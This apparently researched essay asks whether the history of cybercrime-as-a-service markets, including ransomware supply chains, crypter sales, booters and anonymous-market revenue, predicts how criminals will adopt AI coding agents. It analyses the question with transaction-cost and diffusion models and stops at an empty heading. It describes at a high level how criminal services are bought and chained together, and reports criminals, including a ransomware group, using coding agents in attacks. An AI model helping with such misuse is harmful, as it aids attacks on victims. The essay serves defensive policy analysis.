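# Do cybercrime-as-a-service markets predict how criminals will take up AI coding agents?

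## What is being compared, and what would count as a correct prediction?

Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal capabilities, such as attacks, malware or access to hacked networks, to other criminals. The trade took shape in the 2000s, and researchers have since documented what criminals bought from one another, what they paid, and which goods never sold well. An AI coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can write, run and correct code with little supervision. Large numbers of ordinary programmers began using these agents around the start of 2026, as did some criminals. The question is whether the record of cybercrime-as-a-service predicts how widely, how quickly and for what purposes other criminals will adopt them.

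People who plan defences have to take a view on this. Britain's National Crime Agency, for example, goes after the suppliers who make it easier for other people to commit cybercrime, and sorts what they supply into "pillars" such as infrastructure, financial services and initial access. This makes sense as long as many criminals depend on a few suppliers. Arresting a supplier achieves less if coding agents let criminals build for themselves what they used to rent, and more if the agents mostly make existing suppliers more productive. Both outcomes would count as "criminals adopting AI", but the first is a reason to spend less on pursuing suppliers and the second is a reason to spend more.

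### From hackers to rented services

In the 1980s and early 1990s, cybercrime was the work of a small number of fairly skilled people who built their own tools and shared what they knew on bulletin boards. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how it then became a service business. The web brought in many beginners, known as "skids", who ran other people's tools without much idea of how they worked. Some toolmakers began to sell their tools, but these were hard to use, so a side business developed in helping customers configure them. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. The clearest example is a booter, a paid service that floods a target with traffic to knock it offline, without the customer ever handling the software.

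Economists would call this a change in the make-or-buy decision, the choice between producing something and buying it. Buying becomes easy once a good is commoditized, meaning standardized enough that any seller's version will do. In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) sum this up as "a booter is a booter" and observe that a criminal in such a market can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy".

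Some definitions of the service model are broader than others. *Cybercrime as a Service* (Mauko, Johnson and Mariconti, 2026), a review of 195 articles, describes a skilled actor who sells a whole attack to non-technical subscribers. This fits booters well but ransomware less well, because much of the ransomware trade is between people who each have some skill and sell one part of the job.

### One ransomware attack, and who supplies it

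Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, shows the route of a typical attack.

A criminal often starts with no particular victim in mind. They rent a "stealer", malware that collects saved passwords, for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. From another seller they get a crypter, a tool or service that disguises malware from security software. They may also use a phishing service to send the emails. The stolen logins then go on sale in a marketplace, where most cost under $100.

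The next buyer is often an initial access broker, who buys logins in bulk, tests them, works out which ones open a company's network, looks up how much the company is worth, and resells the good ones for thousands of dollars. An "affiliate" buys the access and carries out the break-in, commonly with tools that legitimate security testers also use. The ransomware comes from another group, which gives its affiliates a web portal, a fresh build for each customer, often a channel for negotiating with the victim, and a site for publishing stolen data if the victim refuses to pay. Until recently the group took about 45% of the ransom, but competition has since pushed that share down.

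The last step is cash-out, in which criminals turn stolen data or access into money they can spend. Victims pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, so criminals pay "mixing" services to hide where the coins came from. One of these services, Cryptomixer, mixed over €1.3 billion in Bitcoin from 2016 until police closed it in November 2025, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026).

One access broker's case gives some idea of the terms. In March 2026 a court in Indiana sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, to 81 months in prison. He had found ways into company networks and sold them to the Yanluowang ransomware group, among others, with actual losses of over $9 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He charged up to $1,000 for access plus a percentage of the profits, and two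 of his victims paid about $1.5 million between them, according to IT Pro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. A seller who takes a share of the ransom is more like a business partner than a shopkeeper, and he has to trust people he may never have met to tell him what the victim paid.

Not every group buys at each step. The Conti ransomware group kept most of the chain in-house and paid most of its operators a salary plus commission, though such groups still use the market for some things. Analysts also divide the chain differently. Van Wegberg and colleagues found four main stages in most of the criminal business models they examined: development, distribution, takeover of the victim's machine or account, and cash-out. Huang, Siegel and Madnick, in *Systematically Understanding the Cyber Attack Business*, counted 24 activities that someone could offer as a service.

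How an attack is divided into parts matters for the comparison because a coding agent affects some parts more than others. It helps most directly with development, which was already cheap. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency note that writing ransomware is not technically challenging, and that the source code of the well-known strain Dharma went on sale for as little as $2,000. So even an agent that made malware free might not change the cost of a whole attack much, unless it also helped with steps that involve no malware, such as finding someone to launder a million dollars.

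### A chatbot that answers and an agent that acts

Much of the early argument about AI and crime concerned chatbots. A person asks a chatbot about code, copies and runs the answer, and returns with the error message if it fails. Hughes and colleagues compare this to the cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites that programmers used before. It takes some of the same skill, since the person has to notice what went wrong and ask about it sensibly.

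An agent differs in two ways. Its developers have trained the model to produce structured requests as well as text, such as a request to read or write a file. A program wrapped around the model carries out those requests and returns the results, along with the relevant parts of the code. Repeating this process in a loop lets the system write a script, run it, read the error and try again without a person in between. This made "vibe coding" practical, which means producing software by describing it in ordinary language, with little attention to the code. Experienced programmers use the same tools but break the work into small steps and check each one, which some call "vibe engineering".

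For a criminal without skills, a coding agent is more like a booter than a manual because it does some of the work as well as explaining it. But a booter's owner wants criminal customers, supports them, and has already decided what the product does. The companies behind the best-known coding agents forbid criminal use and can close a user's account, and the user must still decide what to build and recognize whether it works.

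### Four things that can spread

"AI is spreading among cybercriminals" can mean that they talk about it more, buy it more, or use it more in crimes, or that there are more crimes or worse ones. Researchers measure these in different places, and one can increase without the others.

Talk is the easiest to count, because anyone can collect posts from an open forum. Purchases leave some trace in listings and reviews, but they can also mislead. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in forum scams involving fake resale of access to Claude, Anthropic's model. Buyers who fall for these scams pay without getting access, so their purchases don't count as adoption. Use in crime is harder to see from outside. In a survey of ransomware victims, 84% reported that attackers had exploited AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*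 (October 2026). Victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, and even if the figure is right, it is compatible with more ransomware attacks than before, fewer, or the same number carried out with less manual work.

On the forums that Hughes and colleagues follow, mentions of Claude climbed rapidly in early 2026, as its use for everyday coding took off there. In April, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that the number of "nationally significant" incidents the centre handled was "fairly steady", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* reported. Anyone who had used the forum counts to forecast serious attacks would have expected that number to jump.

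The steady figure needs some care, though, because it was steady at a high level. The NCSC handled 204 such incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. Someone who looked only at that increase, which came when forum users were already discussing AI a good deal, could have drawn the opposite lesson and blamed it on AI, with about as little justification. A few months is also a short time for a new tool to show up in a national count.

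Evidence from the forums is consistent with the example. Hughes and colleagues found no sign of major structural disruption on the hacking side of the business up to July 2026. In one recurring type of thread, a user announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money.

Forum discussion can also fall while use grows. Threads about using AI to write web articles, a common practice among people who farm advertising revenue, peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the method had started to work, so there was less left to discuss. If they are right, a decline in posts may be a sign of successful adoption, and a forecaster who uses post counts to measure use will sometimes be wrong even about whether use is rising or falling.

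### Three kinds of attacker

Another problem with comparing forum posts to the NCSC's count is that they largely concern different people. Horne said that most of the nationally significant incidents originate directly from nation states, whereas most people asking for cheap Claude accounts on a hacking forum don't work for one.

At least three populations need to be considered separately. Forum criminals meet on message boards that anyone can join, and they are by far the easiest to study. Organized groups can look like firms. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency describe one, EvilCorp, as having offices, salaries, and holiday and sick pay. State hackers work for governments, often on espionage, and do not need each operation to make a profit.

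Which of them matters most depends on what one is defending. The National Cyber Security Centre believed that about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026 had links to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. But according to RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), the most disruptive attacks in Britain in 2025, on the retailers M&S and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, were ordinary crime and not the work of a state.

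Evidence about one population applies to another only if there is a reason to think the two are alike in the relevant ways. Hughes and colleagues say that open forums give little insight into closed groups or larger actors. In November 2026, Woollacott reported in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* that the 3AM ransomware group had run AI-automated attacks in a campaign that hit schools. This report and the forum findings can both be true, because a ransomware crew has money, an existing business in which to use the tool, and no reason to post about it.

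The populations are not completely separate. Europol describes forums as places where criminal groups recruit and vet newcomers, and says that state-linked actors are now also customers of the service trade, hiring criminals for disruptive attacks. A technique could therefore spread from one population to another through sale or recruitment. How long that takes would have to be measured, and may well differ by technique.

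### What a forecast has to commit to

A prediction is testable only if it specifies who will adopt the tool, for which task, how fast, and up to what ceiling. Many published forecasts omit most of these details. Mauko and colleagues conclude from their review that further commercialization will lower the barrier to entry, make attacks more sophisticated and make the providers harder to shut down. These claims may all be true, but without a date, group or quantity, it is hard to say what would count against them.

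The NCSC makes a more testable prediction in its assessment of AI and the cyber threat up to 2027. It judges fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expects that skilled people will have to stay in the loop until then. This specifies a task, a date and, roughly, a population. People could still argue over what counts as "advanced", and one counterexample would weaken the claim without refuting it, because the NCSC says only that such attacks are unlikely. Even so, planners can act on the prediction and check it in 2028.

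Forecasters most often leave out the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising, but they can learn very little from early data without it. Suppose that 5% of the people who sell malware on forums use coding agents a year after the agents appear. That figure would fit both the start of a slow climb to 90% and the midpoint of a climb that stops at 10%.

Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes but predict neither. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI piecemeal for coding and chores, and their businesses stay organized much as they were. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", agents automate so much that one person can buy a product that does the work of a whole criminal gang. A forecast based on the history of cybercrime services has to place a specific group somewhere between the two. One such forecast is that by the end of 2027 most people who sell crypters on open forums will use coding agents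 for routine programming, but few of their customers will, because they can go on buying the finished product. This forecast would be wrong if the sellers didn't take up agents, or if the customers started to build their own crypters and stopped buying them.

The forecast based on the history of crime services would also need to be more accurate than a simpler one, that criminals take up whatever ordinary programmers take up, at about the same time and for the same routine tasks. The simpler forecast has done rather well so far. In early 2026, forum users took to Claude much as legitimate industry did, and mostly for generic coding. When both forecasts make the same correct prediction, that is no evidence that the history of crime services added anything. The forecasts differ over the customers of those services, who would start coding along with everyone else if the simpler forecast were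 right.

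## How far did crime services spread, and what stayed hard to buy?

Whether customers of crime services have a reason to start coding depends on what they could already buy. Researchers who counted listings and sales found a lot of stolen card data, very little software, and nothing at all for some parts of a cybercrime. Industry reports in the 2010s, by contrast, often gave the impression that a newcomer could rent every part.

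### What eight anonymous markets sold

Anonymous markets are websites, best known for drugs, where buyers and sellers hide who they are. A 2018 study by van Wegberg and colleagues covered eight of them between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. After excluding most drug offerings, the researchers had about 44,000 listings and over 564,000 transactions. The markets published no sales figures, so they estimated sales by counting customer reviews, which only a buyer could leave. They labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

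To decide what to look for, they took eight known criminal business models, such as ransomware and the resale of stolen cards, and worked out 13 parts that someone running such a business might want to buy. They could measure sales of ten:

| Part of a crime | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (stolen cards, accounts, guides, currency exchange) | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites (hacked servers, proxies, web design) | 664 | $286,405 |
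| Email (address lists, spam services) | 550 | $97,280 |
| Phone (hacked phone accounts, lists of numbers) | 261 | $74,587 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of infected machines) | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) | 115 | $17,603 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |

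These add up to about $8.5 million, and 93% of it is cash-out. Money laundering wasn't necessarily easy to buy, though. The best-selling cash-out listings offered card numbers and full card details, which buyers still had to turn into money, and many others were only guides.

All malicious software (malware, remote access tools, phone apps and exploits) brought in about $104,000 in six years, or roughly $17,000 a year across all sellers. Sales to consumers, such as a handful of Netflix logins or a fake passport, added nearly $7 million, bringing the total that van Wegberg and colleagues report to at least $15 million. They excluded about $13.5 million from custom orders and a mixed "other" category, which included some misfiled drugs and luxury goods.

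They found no listings for the remaining three parts, even when they searched by keyword: malicious JavaScript, "customer service" for the victims of extortion and scams, and webinjects, which alter a bank's web page in the victim's browser. Some of the other parts were on sale only in a narrow form. Two strains of ransomware dominated the malware listings, although criminals also want other kinds of malware. Phone scammers need people who can talk a victim into paying, but the phone listings offered accounts and numbers. Tutorials sold well in several categories, but the buyer still has to do the work.

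All these figures are minimums, because not every buyer leaves a review. For AlphaBay as a whole, including drugs, the same method gave about $223 million in sales, while a US forfeiture complaint put deposits at about $450 million. Van Wegberg and colleagues think the complaint somewhat overstates the total. Even if their estimates missed half of all sales, the trade in malicious software on these markets was tiny.

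### Why strangers can sell some goods and not others

The researchers had expected some parts to sell better than others, based on transaction-cost economics. The economist Oliver Williamson used this theory to explain why firms buy some things and make others. Buying from someone has costs beyond the price, such as the costs of finding them, agreeing on terms and making sure they keep their word. When those costs get too high, a firm does the work itself.

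Asset specificity (*k*) and safeguards (*s*) matter most. Asset specificity is the degree to which a good suits only one buyer, seller or use. Safeguards are whatever protects each side if the other cheats.

When *k* is zero, the good is fully commoditized. An unhappy buyer can switch sellers, and the seller can find another buyer, so neither needs to know much about the other. An anonymous market suits this kind of trade well because it has reviews, rules and escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Sellers also have a reason to standardize their goods, since that lets them reach more buyers.

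When *k* is above zero, somebody has to make an investment specific to one deal. Suppose a developer spends two months writing malware for a single company's payment system. Because only one customer wants the result, that customer can then offer half the agreed price. If the customer pays in advance, the developer can disappear or refuse to fix the program when it breaks. Without safeguards (*s* = 0), people make such deals, if at all, in small invitation-only groups whose members know one another's records. They can also build safeguards into the deal (*s* > 0), such as payment in stages. If adequate safeguards cost too much, the buyer writes the malware himself or brings in someone who can, which economists call vertical integration.

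A booter is close to the first case. The customer chooses a target, pays, and soon sees whether it goes offline. If it doesn't, the customer can switch to another booter. Custom malware is close to the second. The buyer may not be able to judge the code, will probably need changes later, and can't easily replace the person who wrote it.

The eight markets did not fit the theory perfectly, because they were designed for strangers but handled a fair amount of trade that was not fully standard. Their sellers posted 6,310 custom listings, each meant for one buyer, which brought in $5.8 million. Many were only for unusual quantities of ordinary goods, but van Wegberg and colleagues also mention a modified keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Perhaps people who had already done business together used the markets for their escrow.

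### The dull work behind a booter

A booter's owner has to find and keep particular people to run it, even though it may be a standard product for its customers. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, and on posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Most interviewees described tedious maintenance when asked how they spent their time.

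A booter needs a source of attack traffic and a website that takes payments and orders. The largest ones run on dozens of rented servers. Someone has to set these up, keep them secure, try to avoid bans from hosting companies and move everything when a company bans them anyway. Someone else answers customers who can't work out how to pay or use the site. Few competent people want to manage the servers, and a booter can quickly lose its reputation and customers when a server manager quits.

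This work also earns little respect among hackers, who admire technical skill. Collier and colleagues argue that boredom leads to burnout, which causes services to close. Their interviewees had answered requests posted on booters' own sites and chat channels, so they may not be typical. But forums need the same kind of work, and abandoned ones fill up with spam. Moderators approve posts, handle complaints and ban troublemakers, often for nothing or for around $20 a month.

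Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts that appeared in 2007, is a useful case for thinking about cheap software. Criminals at first paid several thousand dollars for a copy. After the source code leaked, the price fell to nothing, and people in the Zeus trade began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program instead. This service business grew and opened Zeus to less skilled customers.

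Zeus may also help explain why webinjects were missing from the anonymous markets. Setting up Zeus included choosing which extra fields to add to a particular bank's page. This custom work has to be redone when the bank changes its site, so it suits a continuing arrangement better than a one-off sale.

### Crypters, which spoil within days

Crypters fall somewhere between booters and custom malware. A seller can supply the same crypter to many customers, but it soon stops working. Once antivirus companies learn to recognize the disguise it puts around a file, they can catch every other file with the same disguise.

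Sellers therefore offer both shared and private disguises. *Understanding crypter-as-a-service in a popular underground marketplace* (De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo, 2024) draws on 1,492 threads from the crypter section of HackForums, a large English-language forum, covering 13 years up to April 2023. One seller there charged $147 for lifetime use of a shared version and $399 for three months of a private one. In the theory's terms, the private version has a higher *k*, and the customer pays extra for something other people aren't using.

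De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo also tested a popular crypter, using a June 2022 version that antivirus companies already knew. They ran two files through it and scanned them with dozens of antivirus programs before and after. No program flagged the ordinary Windows calculator before, but 54 of 71 did afterwards. Detections of a cryptocurrency miner rose from 22 of 68 programs to 36 of 66. The out-of-date crypter had made both files look more suspicious. The researchers had no current version to compare it with, but the result shows why customers pay for updates.

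On exploit.in, a Russian-language forum that charges $200 to join, sellers mostly offer this upkeep. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines 491 threads there from January 2020 to August 2025. At the cheap end, an automated service on the messaging app Telegram charged $5 per file and refreshed its disguise every four hours, while at the expensive end one long-running operator charged $3,000 a month. Some sellers promised a free replacement if antivirus software detected the file within three to seven days.

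Some buyers found the public services too slow, unstable or crowded, and advertised for a full-time developer who would work only for them, at $5,000 to $15,000 a month. A few offered to put the first month's pay in escrow. These criminals made the less familiar make-or-buy choice: they could easily buy a service but chose to hire someone to make their own. They needed a crypter every day and sharing one was a risk, so they had a reason to hire that someone with a single file to disguise did not.

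### Buyers paid attention to the seller

Experienced members of exploit.in told one another that most crypter sellers were frauds or did poor work. Some of them may have wanted to discredit competitors, but the forum's moderators evidently worried about bad sellers too. They closed suspicious sellers' threads until the sellers paid deposits, usually $500 to $1,500, and pressed members to use escrow. Jeannot and colleagues also quote a buyer asking why anyone would deal with a seller who had no reputation or deposit.

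Evidence from AlphaBay supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears. *Go See a Specialist?* (Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020) examines why one listing sold well while another for the same thing did not. It sorts the 1,339 sellers behind 7,543 listings for criminal goods into five profiles. For example, "professionals" had been on the market for a long time and sold many things, while "loafers" had typically posted one listing and made $22.

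They then compared how much of the variation in sales different models explained, as measured by pseudo-*R*². A model with only product type and time on sale scored 0.32. Adding the seller's profile raised the score to 0.43. Adding listing features instead, such as price, refund policy and customer support, raised it to 0.41. A model with all of these scored 0.47.

So the seller's profile predicted sales better than product features did, but not by much. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because one of the six characteristics used to define the profiles was the number of sales a seller had made. Some of the product features also relate to trust. Listings with a refund policy sold 53% more than similar listings without one, and listings with customer support sold 43% more. Buyers seem to have cared about reliability, whether they judged it by the seller's record or by what the seller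 promised.

Specialists did no better than the average "freelancer" after controlling for product features. Professionals, who mostly sold across several categories, sold two and a half times as much as freelancers. These findings are somewhat at odds with the usual explanation that crime services grew because each seller got very good at one thing.

### Why one missing part matters

In their 2018 study, Van Wegberg and colleagues inferred that criminals still could not outsource some critical parts of a ransomware business. The FBI put the takings from ransomware at over $1 billion in 2016, yet all the malware on the eight anonymous markets, including ransomware, had sold for less than $60,000 in six years. If newcomers could put together a ransomware business from parts on sale, profits that large should have attracted many of them, and their purchases should have produced rapid growth.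 The study found growth, but it was not rapid.

One missing part can matter a lot, because criminals who buy services depend on suppliers who have suppliers of their own. Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, give the example of a spammer who advertises fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer needs fake accounts, and the account seller needs internet addresses that Twitter hasn't blocked, workers to solve the puzzles that keep out bots, and phone numbers that can receive verification codes. The spammer also needs web hosting and a partner who will take card payments and ship the bags.

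In this chain, only the people who buy handbags bring in money from outside. Thomas and colleagues call an activity that brings in outside money a profit centre, and the services behind it support centres. Support centres can't survive by selling to one another, so they lose their income if the profit centre fails. Fake antivirus software, for example, brought in about $130 million between 2008 and 2010, but the business collapsed in 2011 after banks, police and researchers froze its payments and dismantled a botnet that spread the software. Its developers could presumably have kept writing it, but they had no way to get paid.

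Services also differ in how much they need from other criminals. Workers who solve puzzles need hardly anything, but an exploit kit, a bundle of exploits for sale, is useless without unpatched flaws and a stream of visitors to infect. Criminals who already have the other parts gain the most when one part gets cheaper.

Another possible answer to the ransomware puzzle, besides a missing part, is that the newcomers may have been doing the work in-house. Spammers in the 1990s handled everything from the emails to the warehouse, and began to divide up the work partly because blocklists and new laws made spamming harder. Thomas and colleagues warn that criminals who still work in-house have little need to advertise or shop on forums, so researchers rarely see them. They also say that almost everything was for sale, but nobody knew how many criminals bought it.

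### The trade outside the anonymous markets

Alternatively, the newcomers might have been buying elsewhere, and there is good evidence that they were for at least one service, hosting. The eight markets recorded $1,182 in hosting sales. Over roughly the same period, MaxiDed, a company that rented out servers and openly told customers which kinds of abuse it allowed, took in $3.4 million. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the company's records, which Dutch and Thai police seized in 2018. Not every customer was necessarily a criminal, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. People rent hosting by the month from a company with its own website, so the researchers who counted market listings saw almost none of it.

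Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions and to affiliate programmes, which much of the ransomware trade uses. A group that takes a share of each ransom has no price to list and gets no customer reviews.

Still, Noroozian and colleagues estimate from MaxiDed's records that the company made well under $280,000 in profit over seven years. It charged only 40% to 54% more than the price of similar servers that did not allow abuse. A lack of demand held the business back, and it had far more servers on offer than customers wanted.

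The missing trade might also have been on forums. *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) examined the market section of Hack Forums from November 2007 to December 2018. It compiled a list of 28 crime services from earlier research and used a classifier to look for them in the opening posts of 1.1 million threads. About 16% of the posts concerned a service, and 3% concerned criminal products such as malware. Game, email and social media accounts were the largest group, at 40%.

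Akyazi and colleagues found only nine of the 28 services on Hack Forums. Botnets, fake popularity on social media, and traffic (which includes booters) made up over 60% of both supply and demand. But their method could miss rare services, because they trained the classifier on examples from a sample of 12,000 posts and dropped any service with fewer than five examples. A service that appeared once in every 10,000 posts would have had about 110 threads in the whole section and could still have been missing from the sample. So the other 19 services were rare on Hack Forums, but not necessarily absent.

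Supply and demand were fairly even for most services. The main exceptions were hacking for hire and phone verification, where over 70% of posts came from would-be buyers, and hosting for criminals, where over 70% came from sellers. Hacking for hire is highly customized because each customer wants a particular account or system broken into. People on Hack Forums kept asking for it and had trouble finding it, roughly as transaction cost theory predicts.

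For every service, at least half of the sellers asked buyers to continue by private message or on a chat app. Akyazi and colleagues could therefore count offers and requests but not sales. They don't know what buyers and sellers agreed on, or whether a standard public offer became a custom job in private, so a forum count may miss most of the custom trade.

### Growth since 2017

The trade in crime services on the anonymous markets grew up to 2017. Excluding cash-out, average monthly revenue tripled between 2013 and 2017, but only from about $5,000 to $15,000. On Hack Forums, trading posts peaked in 2011 and 2012 and then declined, and the share that concerned services hardly changed up to the end of 2018. Service trade did not move to the forum after police closed the big anonymous markets. Akyazi and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the common belief that services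 were taking over cybercrime.

There is less evidence for the years since. In the crypter section of HackForums, activity fell sharply after 2011, the year hackers leaked the personal details of nearly 200,000 members. It picked up slightly in 2020, perhaps because of the pandemic lockdowns. Of the 100 most viewed threads, only 15 had been active since 2020. The decline might mean that fewer people were buying crypters, or equally that buyers had left a forum with a damaged reputation.

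The exploit.in study shows that a crypter trade with regular customers and high prices existed elsewhere in the same years. But Jeannot and colleagues could see only advertised prices and claims, so they could not tell how many crypters anyone sold or whether sales were rising.

None of these studies repeats the 2018 revenue count for the period after AlphaBay closed in July 2017. Neither the decline on HackForums nor the high prices on exploit.in proves that crime services as a whole shrank or grew. The researchers compare the sites only on quality. Jeannot and colleagues describe the trade on exploit.in as more professional than that on HackForums, and think the two forums serve different kinds of criminals. If they are right, a beginner on an open forum and a malware operator on a closed one had quite different options when coding agents arrived.

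## What would that record predict about a new criminal tool?

Counts of old listings and sales can't predict how criminals will take up a new tool without a theory of diffusion, the spread of new tools or practices through a population over time. The best-known such theory comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who drew on more than 500 earlier studies from fields such as farming, education and medicine for his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Criminologists have made little use of the theory, but Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) apply it to criminals and AI in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*.

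### What makes a tool spread

According to Rogers, five attributes of an innovation affect how fast people take it up. What counts is how potential users see the tool, which may differ from how well it works. Booters do well on nearly all five, while coding agents are more mixed:

| Attribute | Booter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage over what people already use | Large for anyone who can't run an attack | Large for someone who writes code every week, small for someone who buys finished tools |
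| Compatibility with needs and habits | Made for this use | The best-known companies forbid criminal use and can monitor what users type |
| Complexity | Low: choose a target and pay | Easy to start, but the user has to judge whether the result works |
| Trialability, or how easily people can test it | A few pounds buys an attack | A free or cheap account is often enough |
| Observability, or how easily others can see the results | The target goes offline | Others may see a finished program but not how someone made it |

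The theory's five attributes have no fixed weights, so they can't simply be added up. A poor fit with people's habits can outweigh a clear benefit. In one of Rogers's cases, a two-year campaign to get villagers in Los Molinos, Peru, to boil their drinking water largely failed because the villagers thought of boiled water as something for sick people.

Rogers also sorted adopters by when they adopt: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). Innovators like to try things and don't mind uncertainty. Early adopters are choosier, and the early majority pays attention to their opinions. The late majority wants more evidence or some social pressure, and laggards distrust anything that upsets their routine. The running total of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling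 off.

The percentages come from dividing a bell curve at fixed distances from its average, so every innovation has 2.5% innovators by definition. They are also shares of the people who eventually adopt, so a forecaster can't tell which group today's users belong to without knowing how many people will adopt in total.

### An equation for the S-curve

The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave the curve a mathematical form in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In its usual notation, the Bass model is:

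dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and *dF/dt* is how fast that share is growing. The second bracket, 1 − *F*, is the share who have yet to adopt. The first bracket is the yearly rate at which those people adopt. In that rate, *p* stands for outside influence, such as advertising and news, and *qF* for imitation, which gets stronger as more people have the product.

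With the invented values *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4, people adopt at a rate of 1% a year at the start, when there is nobody to imitate. Once a quarter have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 11% a year. Growth is fastest just before half have adopted, because after that too few people are left to join. This peak comes at ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*), which here is ln(40)/0.41, or about 9 years. Raising *p* to 0.05 brings the peak forward to ln(8)/0.45, or about 4.6 years.

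| Years since launch | Share adopted, *p* = 0.01 | Share adopted, *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% |
| 5 | 14% | 49% |
| 9 | 49% | 86% |
| 15 | 92% | 99% |

For coding agents, *p* is probably high by the standards of criminal tools, since large companies advertise them widely to programmers. *q* is harder to guess, because criminals copy one another but also hide how they work. If secrecy cut *q* in half, to 0.2, the peak would move from 9 years to about 14 when *p* = 0.01, but only from 4.6 years to 5.5 when *p* = 0.05. Mistrust among criminals would therefore delay their adoption of coding agents much less than their adoption of a tool they could hear about only from one another.

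Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. But the model describes first purchases of a product that stays much the same. A criminal may try a coding agent, give up on it, and come back when a better one appears, and the model has no term for that.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Because *F* is a share of eventual adopters, it always ends at 100%. To forecast a number of people, one also needs *m*, the total who will ever adopt. If *N* is the number of adopters so far, the equation becomes:

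dN/dt = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

While *N* is small compared with *m*, the last term hardly matters. Growth then depends almost entirely on *pm* and *q* − *p*, and very different ceilings can give similar values for both. Here are two invented groups of criminals taking up coding agents:

| Years since launch | Adopters if the ceiling is 1,000 (*p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.4) | Adopters if the ceiling is 5,000 (*p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.3) |
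|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 58 |
| 2 | 140 | 135 |
| 3 | 241 | 236 |
| 4 | 359 | 367 |
| 10 | 908 | 2,031 |

For four years the two groups' adopter counts differ by less than 4%, far less than the error in any estimate made from forum posts. By year ten, one group has more than twice as many adopters as the other and is still growing.

Researchers who fit such models anyway tend to underestimate how many people will eventually adopt. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, note that the estimate is often close to the number who had already adopted when the data ended. Someone who fitted the model to coding agents in 2026 could easily conclude that adoption was nearly over. Dupont and colleagues sensibly say it is too early to predict how steep the curve for criminal AI will be.

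### What a criminal business needs to grow

Even a correct adoption curve would only give the number of users. How much crime they commit depends on the rest of their business, and Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, offer a framework for that. They treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divide the growth of a new type of crime into six stages. Ransomware can illustrate them:

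1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Ransomware needs victims who can't work without their files and a way for them to pay anonymously.
2. **Barriers to entry** keep people out. Ransomware code is cheap, so getting into a company's network is a bigger barrier.
3. **Paths to scale** let the business grow. Ransomware groups recruited affiliates and moved from individual victims to companies.
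4. **Bottlenecks** hold growth back. Someone has to negotiate with each victim and launder the payment.
5. **Weak defenders** fail to stop the growth. When companies relied on backups, the gangs began stealing data as well, so that they had something else to threaten.
6. **Saturation** sets the eventual limit, for example when too many criminals compete for the same victims.

Criminals also have to fund all this out of profits. Anderson and colleagues compare it to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall" in a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security research blog. Hughes and colleagues, who use the same six stages, add that criminals also lose talent to the police and legitimate employers. They expect many criminal experiments to fail before they grow, and successful ones to take a long time.

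Coding agents avoid some of these problems because AI companies have already paid for the research. Hughes and colleagues argue that the underground rarely produces new technology but is good at adapting mature technology from industry and government. Coding agents are closer to the technology criminals have adopted in the past than to the kind they have failed to invent themselves.

### Forces that slow criminals down

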